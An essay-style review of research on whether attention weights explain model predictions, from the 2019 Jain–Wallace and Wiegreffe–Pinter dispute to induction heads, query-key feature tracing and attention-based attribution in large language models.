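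The search for replacement weights had a lot of freedom because an average IMDb review has 179 tokens and the classifier returns a single number. By the counting argument behind the proof that weights need not be unique, the weights can change in 177 independent directions without changing the score. Wiegreffe and Pinter point out that predictions were harder to preserve in question answering on CNN articles, where the model chooses among many answers. In Jain and Wallace's question-answering examples, the replacement weights often moved to another token of the same type as the right answer.

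In their survey of the debate, *Is Attention Explanation?*, Bibal, Cardon and colleagues (2022) report that some later critics went further and called the manipulation meaningless because the altered network is not a trained model. I think this goes too far, because changing one part of a network while holding the others fixed is a normal way to find out what that part does. Serrano and Smith also gave the output layer weights that no attention layer had computed when they set the largest weight to zero. The replacement experiments show how the output layer responds to other weights, but not which other weights the model could have produced.

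The second objection is that finding another explanation doesn't refute the first. Wiegreffe and Pinter hold that attention provides "an explanation; not the explanation". For example, a review may contain two damning phrases, each enough for a negative verdict. A model that attended to the first could have reached the same verdict by attending to the second, but it still attended to the first. Jain and Wallace anticipated this reply. They would want a model to highlight all plausible explanations, but they accept that others may be satisfied with a sufficient one.

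Sarthak Jain later answered both objections in a blog post, summarised in the joint talk *Is "Attention = Explanation"?* (Jain and Wiegreffe, 2023). Jain agreed that researchers should study the attention model rather than a single heat map, but asked why they then print heat maps for a handful of examples. Jain also agreed that a prediction can have several valid causes, but asked whether attention reveals which one the model used. It partly does for the encoder's vectors, since the weights show how much of each vector entered the average, but it doesn't for the words, because the weights don't show what the encoder put into each vector.

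### Equal weights and random seeds

Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests and ran them on Jain and Wallace's two-class tasks, with the same recurrent architecture. They first trained models whose attention weights were always equal. They argue that if such a model does as well as the normal one, the task doesn't need attention and can't show whether attention explains anything. The table gives F1 scores.

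| Data set | Learned weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 |
| Anemia | 0.938 | 0.899 |
| IMDb | 0.902 | 0.879 |
| SST | 0.831 | 0.822 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 0.942 | 0.934 |
| AG News | 0.964 | 0.960 |

They dropped the two news data sets from their further tests and kept SST as a borderline case, although its loss of 0.009 is hardly larger than the 0.008 on 20 Newsgroups. Like the similar comparison by Vashishth and colleagues, the test doesn't show whether an existing classifier relies on its learned weights, which someone reading its heat map needs to know.

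The next test measures how much attention weights vary when a model is retrained with a different *random seed*, which determines the random numbers training starts from. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained eight models with different seeds and calculated how far their attention weights were from the original model's. If retraining alone changes the weights a lot, a large distance found by an adversarial search is less surprising.

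On SST, the weights were surprisingly stable across seeds. On the diabetes task, they were stable for patients with the disease but fairly arbitrary for patients without it. Wiegreffe and Pinter therefore conclude that Jain and Wallace's success in finding weights far from the originals for patients without the disease is less impressive than it looks.

High variance between seeds can also be evidence against using attention weights as faithful explanations, as Jain and Wiegreffe acknowledge in their joint talk. If eight equally good models highlight different words in the same discharge summary, a doctor has little reason to think any one heat map shows the medical reason for the diagnosis. But each model could still rely on different words, and its weights could correctly show which ones.

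### Trained adversaries

To meet their own objection, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained complete models to attend differently. Such an *adversary* imitates the predictions of an original model while keeping its attention weights as far as possible from the original ones. For a text with original prediction $\hat y_b$ and weights $w_b$, the adversary's prediction $\hat y_a$ and weights $w_a$ give the loss

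$$L = \mathrm{TVD}(\hat y_a, \hat y_b) - \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}(w_a \,\|\, w_b), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(a \,\|\, b) = \sum_i a_i \ln \frac{a_i}{b_i} .$$

The Kullback-Leibler divergence (KL) grows as the two sets of weights differ more, and $\lambda$ sets how much this divergence counts relative to imitating the predictions. One set of parameters now has to produce the weights for every text.

With $\lambda = 0$, the adversary is trained only to match the original predictions, and its weights stay close to the original ones, at an average JSD of 0.04 to 0.10. A larger $\lambda$ moves them further away. The table first shows the adversaries that Wiegreffe and Pinter selected as the most accurate among those with a JSD above 0.4, then the ones they trained whose weights were furthest from the original.

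| Data set | JSD, selected | TVD, selected | F1, selected | JSD, most distant | TVD, most distant | F1, most distant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.409 | 0.015 | 0.775 | 0.693 | 0.067 | 0.645 |
| Anemia | 0.481 | 0.017 | 0.942 | 0.693 | 0.086 | 0.872 |
| SST | 0.514 | 0.036 | 0.823 | 0.653 | 0.047 | 0.811 |
| IMDb | 0.405 | 0.014 | 0.906 | 0.691 | 0.038 | 0.888 |

A JSD of 0.4 is a large difference. We would get it if 42% of the weight stayed in place and 58% moved to words that had none before. The selected adversaries reach this distance with about the same F1 as the original models.

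Wiegreffe and Pinter say their trained adversaries are less extreme than Jain and Wallace's. In a review containing "brilliant and moving performances by tom and peter finch", Jain and Wallace's method moved all the weight to one arbitrary word, while the trained adversary left several words with weights above 0.1. At the same distance from the original weights, the trained adversaries also changed the predictions more, so Wiegreffe and Pinter call Jain and Wallace's result a considerable exaggeration.

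The most distant adversaries support Jain and Wallace more strongly than this verdict suggests. On IMDb, an adversary whose weights have almost no overlap with the original ones still has an F1 of 0.888, higher than the 0.879 of a model with equal weights. On SST, the distance could grow with almost no loss in performance. The most distant adversary did clearly worse than a model with equal weights only on the diabetes task (0.645 against 0.706). Wiegreffe and Pinter themselves say that most of their curves plotting prediction change against distance support the claim that the weights are easy to manipulate.

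### Attention weights as guides for a simpler model

In their remaining test, Wiegreffe and Pinter examined whether attention weights are useful outside the model that computed them. They built a classifier that processes each word separately, like Jain and Wallace's averaging encoder, and gave it fixed weights for each text during training and testing. They compared four sources of weights. The adversaries in this test used a stronger setting ($\lambda = 0.001$) than those selected above, and had a JSD of 0.58 on Anemia and 0.62 to 0.65 on the other data sets.

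| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the word-level model | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original recurrent model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The word-level model did better with the recurrent model's weights than with the weights it learned itself. Wiegreffe and Pinter take this as evidence that attention weights are not arbitrary and contain some measure of word importance that does not depend on the model. With the adversaries' weights, the word-level model did badly on three of the four data sets. Its F1 on IMDb was 0.700, only slightly better than the 0.665 a classifier would get by labeling every review positive. On SST, it scored below the 0.666 that the same rule would get.

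Anemia is the exception, because both sets of weights score nearly the same. Wiegreffe and Pinter point to the data set's many positive cases, the few words that indicate a positive case, and the smaller distance between the adversary and the original. The distance probably explains little, since a JSD of 0.58 is not much smaller than 0.62. The share of positive cases matters more, since labeling every patient positive would already score 0.777.

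The test shows that the original weights tend to fall on words that are informative about the label, but not that the recurrent model relied on those words. A careful human annotator who knew nothing about the recurrent model could also supply weights that help a word-level model. In addition, the recurrent model reads the whole text before it sets its weights, so the pattern of weights can pass on information that the word-level model could not get from single words.

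The adversaries' failure is similarly limited as evidence. An adversary predicts well with its own weights because its encoder has put the useful information where those weights fall. A word-level model using the same weights lacks that information. The test therefore shows that the word labels on the adversary's heat map are misleading, but not that the adversary's weights played a smaller part in its predictions than the original model's weights played in that model's predictions.

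### Exclusive, faithful and plausible explanations

Much of the disagreement is about what a second set of weights proves. Jacovi and Goldberg connect Jain and Wallace's experiments with the assumption that a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. Under this assumption, a method that gives different explanations for the same decision on the same text is unfaithful. They connect Wiegreffe and Pinter's adversaries with a different assumption, that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way.

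Both assumptions are doubtful. Two models can make the same predictions in different ways, just as two pupils can get the same answers on a test by different methods. If an adversary reasons differently from the original model, their different heat maps could both be faithful. The adversaries therefore refute a faithful reading of attention only if both models reach their predictions in the same way, and nobody has shown that they do.

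The adversarial weights do show that a heat map is not the only way to reach the prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter confirm that such weights exist for recurrent models on some tasks, and say that this should give pause to researchers looking for "one true, faithful interpretation" of how a model links its inputs to its output. They also accept that if a model can produce several very different sets of weights for the same prediction, attention analysis does not reveal the relationship between inputs and outputs. Their defence is narrower than the title *Attention is not not Explanation* might suggest. They argue that the earlier experiments had not disproved the usefulness of attention, and that whether it can serve as an explanation depends on the task.

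Jain and Wallace's finding is also narrower than their title. They showed that for many texts, the output layer would have returned nearly the same prediction with different attention weights. So a user can't infer from a word's dark shading alone that the prediction depended on the model attending to it. But the diabetes task shows that the finding doesn't hold for every text, and it doesn't mean that the original weights played no part in the computation.

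Wiegreffe and Pinter add that requiring an explanation to be unique makes sense only if it is meant to be faithful. Some researchers define an explanation as a plausible account of a decision, like the reasons people give for their actions afterwards. A decision can have several plausible accounts, so finding a second one does not discredit the first. Human readers would have to judge whether the accounts are plausible, and Jain and Wallace did not ask any to do so.

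In *Explaining machine learning models for natural language*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2020) imagine a system that predicts rain because it believes the god of thunder is angry. Cloud formations would be a more plausible explanation, but the developer needs to know the system's actual reason to correct it. By contrast, a physician who uses attention only to find the relevant passage in a long document may not mind if the model relied on something else, provided the passage supports the diagnosis.

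Bibal and colleagues also describe a philosophical argument by Grimsley, Mayfield and Bursten that attention weights alone cannot be a causal explanation, because nobody can isolate the link between the attention layer and the output from the rest of the model. This seems too strong for a single-layer classifier, where we can hold the vectors fixed and calculate the effect of any change in the weights. The argument is more convincing when we change words instead of weights, since changing a word changes both the vectors and the weights.

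By the end of 2023, the two sides largely agreed. Jain and Wiegreffe both accepted that the two search procedures had found adversarial weights, with varying success, and that attention in recurrent networks can be a faithful explanation under certain conditions, but they gave no general rule for recognising those conditions. Lopardo and colleagues wrote in 2024 that neither side had definitive theoretical support.

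### Information in the attended vectors

Wen, Subbalakshmi and Yang (2022), in *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective*, returned to the same data sets with a question that leaves the words aside. They asked whether the largest weights fall on the vectors that contain the most information about the model's output. Their measure was *mutual information*, which is zero if knowing one quantity says nothing about the other:

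$$I(C; Y) = \sum_{c,\,y} p(c, y)\, \ln \frac{p(c, y)}{p(c)\,p(y)} .$$

To estimate it, they collected the vectors with the largest weight in each text, then those with the second-largest weight, and so on. They sorted the vectors into 50 to 200 clusters and calculated the mutual information between a vector's cluster $C$ and the model's output $Y$, separately for each rank. They then compared the ranking by weight with the ranking by mutual information, using a version of Kendall's tau that counts errors among the largest weights more heavily.

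The average tau depended on how the model computed its attention scores. It was 0.80 for *additive* attention (the small scoring network from the 2014 translation system), 0.74 for a deeper scoring network, and only 0.45 for dot-product attention. Additive attention on a recurrent encoder, the main combination in the 2019 dispute, averaged 0.92.

Wen and colleagues also tested whether attention finds the informative vectors or whether the encoder moves information into whichever vectors attention weights heavily. When they froze the encoder's vectors and trained a new attention layer, agreement was as good as before or slightly better. When they froze the weights and trained a new encoder, agreement fell on all eleven data sets, on most of them by a large amount. Attention therefore seems to learn where the informative vectors are.

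They then trained adversaries using Wiegreffe and Pinter's method, and tau fell by at most 0.09. On AG News, the adversary's weights had a JSD of 0.664 from the original ones, so the two heat maps barely overlapped, but tau fell by only 0.05. Both models gave their largest weights to vectors that were informative about their own output. This fits the view that two different heat maps can each be accurate for the model that produced it. On question answering and SNLI, where the model compares a text with a question or a second sentence, Wen and colleagues could not train adversaries with clearly different weights. Attention may be harder to manipulate in such tasks.

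The high values of tau are averages over a data set. The vectors ranked first can be the most informative on average even if the darkest cell in a particular review marks an uninformative one. Wen and colleagues also found that the order of the weights is not very informative when the weights are close together. They acknowledge that their analysis covers the vectors entering the attention layer and not the input words, where the problem with the film review arose.

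### Heat maps and their readers

Studies with people can show whether heat maps are plausible or useful, but not whether they are faithful. Bibal and colleagues describe a study in which people marked the important words in texts for a classification task. The people agreed about 70% of the time, and the weights of recurrent models matched their choices fairly well, especially for words they agreed on. Another study compared attention with eye movements during question answering and found them more similar on easier questions.

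A sensible-looking heat map can also mislead. *Generating and Evaluating Explanations of Attended and Error-Inducing Input Regions* (2021) tested whether people could predict if a model would answer questions about images correctly. It reports that people who saw only the image and the question were right 57.18% of the time. With attention maps, they were right 56.87% of the time. People tended to expect a correct answer whenever the map highlighted a relevant part of the image, but the model could attend to the right part and still answer wrongly. Developers can even train models so that their attention weights mislead readers about which words the models use.

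Akula and Zhu (2022), in *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, studied trust directly. They assigned 180 students without a technical background to nine groups and showed them how a network classified pictures of birds. One group saw only the predictions, and each of the others also saw one type of explanation. The students then predicted which pictures the network would get right. Five types of explanation highlighted parts of the picture, and none of these did significantly better than no explanation. Explanations did better if they named concepts, such as stripes, or showed what would have changed the decision. Students rated the usefulness of the highlighted pictures between 1.5 and 2.1 on a scale from 0 to 9, and that of the other explanations between 6.1 and 7.4.

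The title overstates what the study shows. The network, VGG-16, has no attention layer, and the five highlighting methods, including LIME and layer-wise relevance propagation, do not display attention weights. Akula and Zhu call their maps "attention" because they show which parts of the picture the network supposedly relied on. Their results are evidence that highlighting regions of a picture does little to increase trust, whatever method produces the highlights. Bastings and Filippova recommend methods of this kind in place of attention, so the result is at least as much a problem for their recommendation as it is for using attention weights as explanations.

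Carvallo, Parra and colleagues (2025), in *User Perception of Attention Visualizations*, did use real attention weights. Five medical experts each classified 200 research articles by type of study, with help from XLNet, a Transformer with an average F1 of 0.97 on this task. The interface showed the last layer's weights, averaged over the heads, as a coloured background, darker or lighter text, or a bar under each word. The experts rated the highlighted words from 1 to 5 after each article.

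For randomised trials, the average rating was 2.34 with darker text and 1.62 with bars. For systematic reviews, it was 2.58 with a coloured background and 1.75 with bars. Bars are the most precise of the three displays, since people compare lengths more accurately than shades, but the experts found them the least helpful. Mental effort was lowest with the coloured background, but the experts felt most successful and least frustrated with no highlighting, perhaps because they were used to the plain interface. With only five participants, the differences between displays are uncertain. Carvallo and colleagues found a much clearer preference for the model's predicted probability, which the experts rated above 4 on average for every type of article.

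## Attention patterns in large language models

The 2019 dispute was about classifiers with a single attention layer. Current language models have hundreds or thousands of heads, and researchers who study these models usually treat a head's *attention pattern*, its full table of weights, as one part of a mechanism. They also examine how the model computes the pattern and what the head does with the vectors it averages, and they test their explanations by altering the model while it runs.

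### Query-key and output-value circuits

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe a head by two matrices in place of the usual four. Let $x_q$ be the vector of the querying token and $x_i$ the vector of a token it may draw on. Leaving out the scaling by $\sqrt d$, the score $s_i$ and the head's output $y$ are

$$s_i = x_q^{\top} W_{QK}\, x_i , \qquad y = \sum_i w_i\, W_{OV}\, x_i ,$$

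where $W_{QK}$ combines the query and key matrices and $W_{OV}$ combines the value and output matrices. The *query-key circuit* determines how much weight each token gets. The *output-value circuit* determines what a token adds to the output per unit of weight.

An attention heat map shows only what the query-key circuit produces, so a reader can't tell from it whether a head copies the words it attends to or lowers their prediction scores, as the copy-suppression head in GPT-2 does.

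Elhage and colleagues studied small models built only from attention layers. They suggested running a one-layer model twice, recording all the attention weights the first time and holding them fixed the second time. With the weights fixed, the score of each possible next word is a sum of contributions from the tokens, and we can read these contributions directly from the model's matrices. Each contribution through a head involves an earlier word, the current word and a possible next word.

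This makes some of the model's mistakes easy to explain. If a head raises the score of "mind" after "keep … in" and of "bay" after "keep … at", it must also raise the score of "bay" after "keep … in". The weight on "keep" depends only on "keep" and the current word, and what the head adds depends only on "keep", so the head can't consider all three words together. Elhage and colleagues often found errors of this kind. A heat map would show a dark "keep" in both phrases but wouldn't reveal the error.

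In deeper models, a head's queries, keys and values can each depend on the output of earlier heads. Elhage and colleagues consider attention patterns easy to interpret when heads act alone but potentially misleading when heads build on each other in these ways. Their main example of this is the induction head.

### An induction head on a repeated sequence

An *induction head* is an attention head that helps a model continue a sequence that appeared earlier in its input. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines it by its behaviour on repeated sequences of random tokens. The head attends to the token that came after the current token's last appearance and raises that token's score as the next token.

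Take the text "lamp crow tin lamp", preceded by a start token. A model that follows the pattern should predict "crow". This takes two heads in different layers:

1. A *previous-token head* in the first layer attends from each token to the one before it, and adds that token's identity to the current vector. The vector at "crow" now also contains "preceded by lamp".
2. The induction head in the second layer forms its query from the current token, "lamp", and its keys from the information about preceding tokens. The query matches the key at "crow".
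3. The induction head's output-value circuit copies "crow" into the prediction.

Suppose a match has a score of 6 and everything else a score of 0. The second "lamp" then distributes its weight as follows.

| Token | Preceding token in its key | Score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | none | 0 | 0.002 |
| lamp | start | 0 | 0.002 |
| crow | lamp | 6 | 0.990 |
| tin | crow | 0 | 0.002 |
| lamp | tin | 0 | 0.002 |

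The heat map of the induction head correctly shows which token the head copied, but not why it attended to "crow". If we replace the first "lamp" with "fork", the key at "crow" contains "fork", no key matches the query, and the weight on "crow" falls from 0.990 to 0.2. The first "lamp" controls where nearly all the weight goes, although its cell is almost white. Removing the previous-token head has the same effect, but that head's heat map shows only that each token attends to the one before it.

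Elhage and colleagues point out that gradients can also miss the first "lamp". When one token has nearly all the weight, the softmax is almost flat. Here the weight on "crow" changes by only about 0.01 per unit of its score, so a slight change to the first "lamp" seems to have little effect. Attention rollout would give the first "lamp" some credit, but it would wrongly count the word as content that the head copied from the position of "crow".

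Elhage and colleagues found that the induction heads in their two-layer model also worked on random tokens, where knowledge of ordinary word order could not help. After correcting a software error, they reported a detail missing from their first account of the circuit: two of these heads also rely on a head that attends to the last several tokens.

### Removing heads and blocking patterns

Olsson and colleagues suspected that induction heads cause most *in-context learning*, meaning that a model predicts later tokens better because it can use the earlier ones. They studied 34 Transformers and removed heads more than 50,000 times. In small models, removing induction heads greatly reduced in-context learning. For large models, their evidence was mainly correlational. For example, induction heads form at the point in training when in-context learning suddenly improves.

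Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, gave causal evidence from two larger models, Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B. To find induction heads, they repeated a sequence of 50 random tokens four times and measured how much weight each head gave to the tokens an induction head would attend to. In Llama-3-8B, about 3% of the heads gave these tokens an average weight of 0.3 or more, and some reached 0.98.

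They then gave the model ten labelled examples of a pattern and asked it to label a new case. In the repetition task, "X H X H" is labelled "Foo" and four random letters are labelled "Bar". The recursion task uses sequences such as "V D D D". In the word task, a fruit followed by an animal is "Foo" and a piece of furniture followed by a profession is "Bar". No example shares a word pair with the new case, so literal copying isn't enough.

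Crosbie and Shutova compared three interventions. The first replaced the output of the strongest induction heads with its average over other texts. The second did the same to random heads in the same layers. The third kept the induction heads but prevented them from attending to tokens that had followed similar tokens earlier. The table shows the accuracy of Llama-3-8B in percent. Guessing would give 50%.

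| Intervention | Repetition | Recursion | Word pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.3 | 91.5 | 99.4 |
| Random heads removed, 1% | 85.9 | 86.5 | 99.3 |
| Induction heads removed, 1% | 59.7 | 67.9 | 96.2 |
| Induction pattern blocked, 1% | 65.3 | 68.7 | 97.3 |
| Random heads removed, 3% | 79.7 | 84.6 | 98.3 |
| Induction heads removed, 3% | 51.5 | 52.9 | 69.4 |
| Induction pattern blocked, 3% | 58.7 | 58.9 | 82.2 |

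Removing a head shows that the model needs it for something. Blocking the pattern is a more specific test, because the head keeps its matrices and loses only certain attention weights. On the letter tasks, blocking causes most of the drop in performance that removal causes, which is good evidence that these weights matter. On the word pairs, blocking 3% of the heads lowers performance by 17 points, and removing them lowers it by 30, so these heads must also contribute in other ways. Blocking also makes the softmax shift the blocked tokens' weight to other tokens, which may cause some of the drop.

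Other models show the same dependence. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) zeroed the output of all induction heads while models learned to predict artificial sequences. Accuracy fell to chance in the models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. It also fell sharply in a model with 3 billion, but stayed above chance. Removing the same number of other heads made little difference.

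Induction heads don't produce in-context copying alone. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) reports the effects of removing the strongest induction head and, separately, the feed-forward network in the same layer from each of eight small open models. Removing the feed-forward network hurt in-context copying about as much as removing the head, or more. In the 70-million-parameter Pythia model, the copying score fell by 2.16 without the feed-forward network and by 1.41 without the head.

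A head's label may also fit only the texts used to find it. Earlier work found that heads can behave quite differently on a broad range of text than on a specific data set. The Transformer Circuits Thread, a series of interpretability articles from Anthropic, cites this as one reason for introducing a tool called HeadVis. For example, a head that scores high on repeated random tokens can perform induction, but it may do something else in ordinary text.

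### Splitting query-key scores into feature pairs

Researchers can work out why a head attends to a token from the matrices of a small model, but the vectors in a large model contain too much information to read directly. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) first break the vectors down with *sparse autoencoders*, separate networks that rewrite a vector as a sum of a few directions called *features*. Researchers can often label a feature, for example as "name of an aunt or uncle", by looking at the texts in which it is active.

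If the query token's vector is a sum of features $u_a$ with strengths $\alpha_a$, and the other token's vector is a sum of features $v_b$ with strengths $\beta_b$, the score is

$$s = \sum_a \sum_b \alpha_a\, \beta_b\; u_a^{\top} W_{QK}\, v_b \;+\; \text{terms for biases and errors} .$$

Each term in the double sum belongs to one pair of features, so sorting the terms by size shows which pairs raised the score and which lowered it. The researchers also calculate how much each head contributes to the link between a feature at one token and a feature at another, to find which heads' scores to examine.

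They applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, which continues "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". Anthropic's earlier method took the attention weights as given, so it showed that the model predicted "Sally" because it had attended to the earlier "Sally", but not why it had attended to that word.

The feature pairs suggest two reasons why some heads carry "Sally" to the second "Aunt". These heads give more weight to names in general, and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. The vector at "Sally" contains the information that this is an aunt's name because other heads had already moved it there from the first "Aunt". The previous-token head and the induction head work together in the same way, but with exact matches instead of categories of words.

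To test this account, Kamath and colleagues weakened the feature for names of aunts and uncles at "Sally", but only where it entered the keys of the relevant heads, which made up roughly 3 to 10% of all heads. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted other names for an aunt. They suspect they had to change so many heads because later heads make up for the ones that stop attending. When they held the attention patterns of all other heads fixed, they needed to change fewer than half as many. If they are right, removing a single head can make it look less important than it is.

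In another of their examples, the model answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. One group of heads attends from the colour to "banana" when the colour is correct, and another group does so when it is wrong. The two groups add different information, which leads to the different answers. A heat map averaged over all the heads could therefore show a similar dark cell at "banana" for both questions, even though the answers differ. Weakening a "yellow" feature and adding a "red" one in the queries shifted attention from the first group to the second and changed the answer from "Yes" to "No".

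Kamath and colleagues acknowledge several limits. The method explains a token's score, but the token's weight also depends on the scores of all the other tokens. In the worked example, the third token's score of 2 gives it a weight of 0.665. If the other two tokens also scored 2, its weight would fall to a third, even though the feature pairs behind its score would be the same. The method does calculate the pairs for competing tokens, but researchers have to look through them by hand. The examples also leave out the effect of position, which should matter if a text mentions two aunts. The autoencoders don't capture everything in the vectors either, and in a multiple-choice example, the leftover errors hid how the model worked out which answer was correct.

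Other researchers pursue the same aim with different methods. Franco and Crovella (2025), in *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, look for the low-dimensional signals that earlier parts of a model write into tokens and that cause a head to attend to those tokens. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* presents a method for finding interpretable components of the query-key space, including some for semantic categories. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) also covers a head's output, which it describes with rules in which a pair of input features makes an output feature more or less likely.

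### Learning how much each head counts

Tracing features takes a lot of work for each prompt. Someone who only wants to know which passages a model relied on for an answer could use the weights directly, if it were clear which heads to trust. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, give each head a learned coefficient for this purpose. Their method, AT2, scores a passage $i$ as

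$$\tau_i = \sum_h \theta_h\, \bar w_{h,i} ,$$

where $\bar w_{h,i}$ is head $h$'s total weight on the passage, averaged over the words of the answer, and $\theta_h$ is the head's coefficient.

Weighting each head by a coefficient can reverse the ranking that a plain average gives. Suppose one head gives passage A a weight of 0.8 and passage B 0.1, and another gives them 0.1 and 0.6. A plain average puts A ahead, 0.45 to 0.35. Coefficients of 0.1 for the first head and 1 for the second put B ahead, 0.61 to 0.18.

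To learn the coefficients, Cohen-Wang and colleagues took 2,000 texts and made 32 versions of each, removing a random half of the tokens each time. They chose the coefficients so that the total score of the remaining tokens tracked the probability of the original answer as closely as possible. This takes about as much computation as 64,000 forward passes (runs of the model on one text). Afterwards, scoring a new text takes less than half the time of one forward pass.

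One baseline for AT2 was a linear model fitted separately to each text, much as in LIME, using 32 to 256 removals per text. One test measured how much the probability of the answer fell after removing the five highest-scoring passages or tokens. The other compared the predicted and actual effects of random removals. On Llama-3.1-8B, Phi-3.5-mini and a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model from DeepSeek, AT2 did about as well as methods that need at least 32 forward passes for every text. It consistently beat gradients and a plain average of the attention weights. Including training, AT2 takes less total computation than a method using 32 passes per text after roughly 2,000 texts.

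The plain average over heads was especially poor on Phi-3.5-mini. In one example, the model answers a question about the shortest field goal in a football match. A head in layer 19 gives large weights to the three distances "27", "21" and "25", two other heads attend to seemingly unrelated words, and the average is highest on a word with no obvious connection to the answer. Averaging hid the useful information in the layer 19 head's weights. Coefficients learned from general instructions worked about as well as coefficients learned from the specific task, so they seem to describe the model more than the task.

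Cohen-Wang and colleagues also used the scores to shorten the context. On HotpotQA, where most of the passages supplied with a question are distractions, keeping only the highest-scoring passages improved the answers more than selecting passages with 32 removals per text did.

AT2 is good evidence that attention weights can support faithful explanations, if "faithful" means that an explanation predicts the effects of removing text. The test favours attention somewhat, because Cohen-Wang and colleagues removed tokens by preventing every head from attending to them. The scores also add up the effects of single tokens, so they miss interactions, such as those between two passages that state the same fact. A head also attends to tokens that are relevant to every likely next word. If "cat" and "dog" are almost equally probable, the weights reflect the evidence for both, although the model writes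 only one of them. AT2 doesn't make a heat map of a single head more reliable, because the map doesn't show the head's coefficient.

*Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) extends the idea to models that reason about images. For each image region, the method collects the average attention weight from every head (1,152 numbers in a model with 32 layers of 36 heads) and uses these to predict what would happen if the model could not attend to that region. It learns only from cases where the model answered correctly, so it may be less reliable when the model is wrong, which is when a user might most want an explanation.

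### Bracket languages

An attention pattern that matches our idea of how to solve a task may not be the model's method, though it is easy to accept as such. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023) examined this in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, using a task with a well-understood solution. The model reads a string of nested brackets of two types and predicts the next bracket. To choose the right closing bracket, a programmer would track the last unclosed bracket. Earlier researchers had found attention heads that put their weight on exactly this bracket.

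Attention can also identify the unclosed bracket with equal weights on every token. Suppose the string is "{()", which "}" must close, and "{" has the value (1, 0), "(" the value (0, 1) and ")" the value (0, −1). With equal weights, the values of the matched pair cancel and the output is (0.333, 0), which identifies "{" as clearly as a weight of 1 on "{" would. The heat map is uniformly grey because only the values distinguish the brackets.

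Wen and colleagues prove that, for a two-layer Transformer with a simple first layer, perfect prediction at every length essentially requires this kind of cancellation. Many attention patterns allow it, including equal weights on all tokens. Wen and colleagues confirmed this by training models whose attention weights were always equal. These models predicted more than 99% of closing brackets correctly.

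To see which patterns ordinary training produces, they also trained two-layer models with one head per layer from 40 random starting points. They compared the second-layer patterns on the same string, using the sum of squared differences. All the models reached at least 97% accuracy.

| Patterns compared | Average difference |
|---|---|
| Trained models with position information | 2.20 |
| Trained models without position information | 2.27 |
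| Trained models with a fixed, simple first layer | 0.24 |
| Random tables of weights | 2.85 |

The first two rows show that the patterns of equally accurate models differ from one another almost as much as random patterns do. Each second layer has learned to use what its own first layer provides, and the patterns become much more alike when the first layer is the same. The differences therefore don't mean that each model's pattern is random, or that a model would work equally well with another model's pattern. As with the adversaries of Wiegreffe and Pinter, a pattern can be important to the model that has it without being necessary for the task.

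The degree to which matched brackets cancelled was more informative about a model's accuracy than the appearance of its attention pattern. On strings of 400 to 500 brackets, far longer than any in training, the models with better cancellation were more accurate, and training that encouraged cancellation improved accuracy.

Wen and colleagues also prove that two networks can share any chosen weight matrix and still compute different functions, so examining the matrices one at a time doesn't solve the problem. They see no conflict between this result and research that reconstructs a whole circuit. The explanation of the induction head is an example of such research, since it covers two heads and the connection between them.

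### Increasing attention to function words

*Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, by Dangal and Shakya, tests whether increasing attention to articles, common prepositions and punctuation marks changes what a model does. The researchers suspected that these tokens carry context forward through a text. They added a constant $\delta$ to the score of every such token, in every head and layer, before the softmax. With $\delta = 2$, the average weight on these tokens at a distance of five tokens rose by 16% in OPT-1.3B and by 24% in LLaMA-3.2-1B.

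The 16 to 24% increase is small. In the worked example, adding 2 to the first token's score more than quadruples its weight, from 0.090 to 0.422. The effect in the experiment is smaller at least partly because the softmax cancels any bonus that competing tokens share. The increase is also relative to weights of about 0.011, so only a small part of the total attention moved.

Dangal and Shakya then measured whether the models' performance declined less with distance.

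- In GPT-2 and LLaMA-3.2-1B, they found no significant improvement.
- In OPT-1.3B, the decline was up to 2.8 percentage points smaller at short distances and up to 1.5 points larger at longer ones, which roughly cancelled out.
- In LLaMA-3.2-3B, it was up to 5 points larger, but this rests on only two runs. The largest harm also came with $\delta = 0.1$, far below the setting at which they had confirmed a shift in attention.

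They confirmed the shift only at a distance of five tokens, but the missing improvements matter most at 40 to 90 tokens, where the bonus may have changed the weights very little.

They conclude that average attention mostly describes a model's processing without controlling it. The results give this some support for averages over all heads, but they provide little evidence about individual heads, because the intervention gave the same bonus to heads with very different functions. When Crosbie and Shutova changed specific weights in about ten of Llama-3-8B's 1,024 heads, accuracy on the repetition task fell by 26 points.

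A second argument in the paper is weaker. Dangal and Shakya gave the models several made-up facts and tested whether they could recall the right name 80 tokens later. OPT-1.3B succeeded in 84% of trials and LLaMA-3.2-1B in 58.5%. Average attention at that distance had fallen by 82% in OPT and 90% in LLaMA, so the model whose attention fell less recalled more. This is what the decline in attention would predict, though the paper describes it as the opposite. Better evidence for Dangal and Shakya's view is that both models recalled names more often as the distance grew, while average attention fell, although the spacing between the facts changed at the same time.

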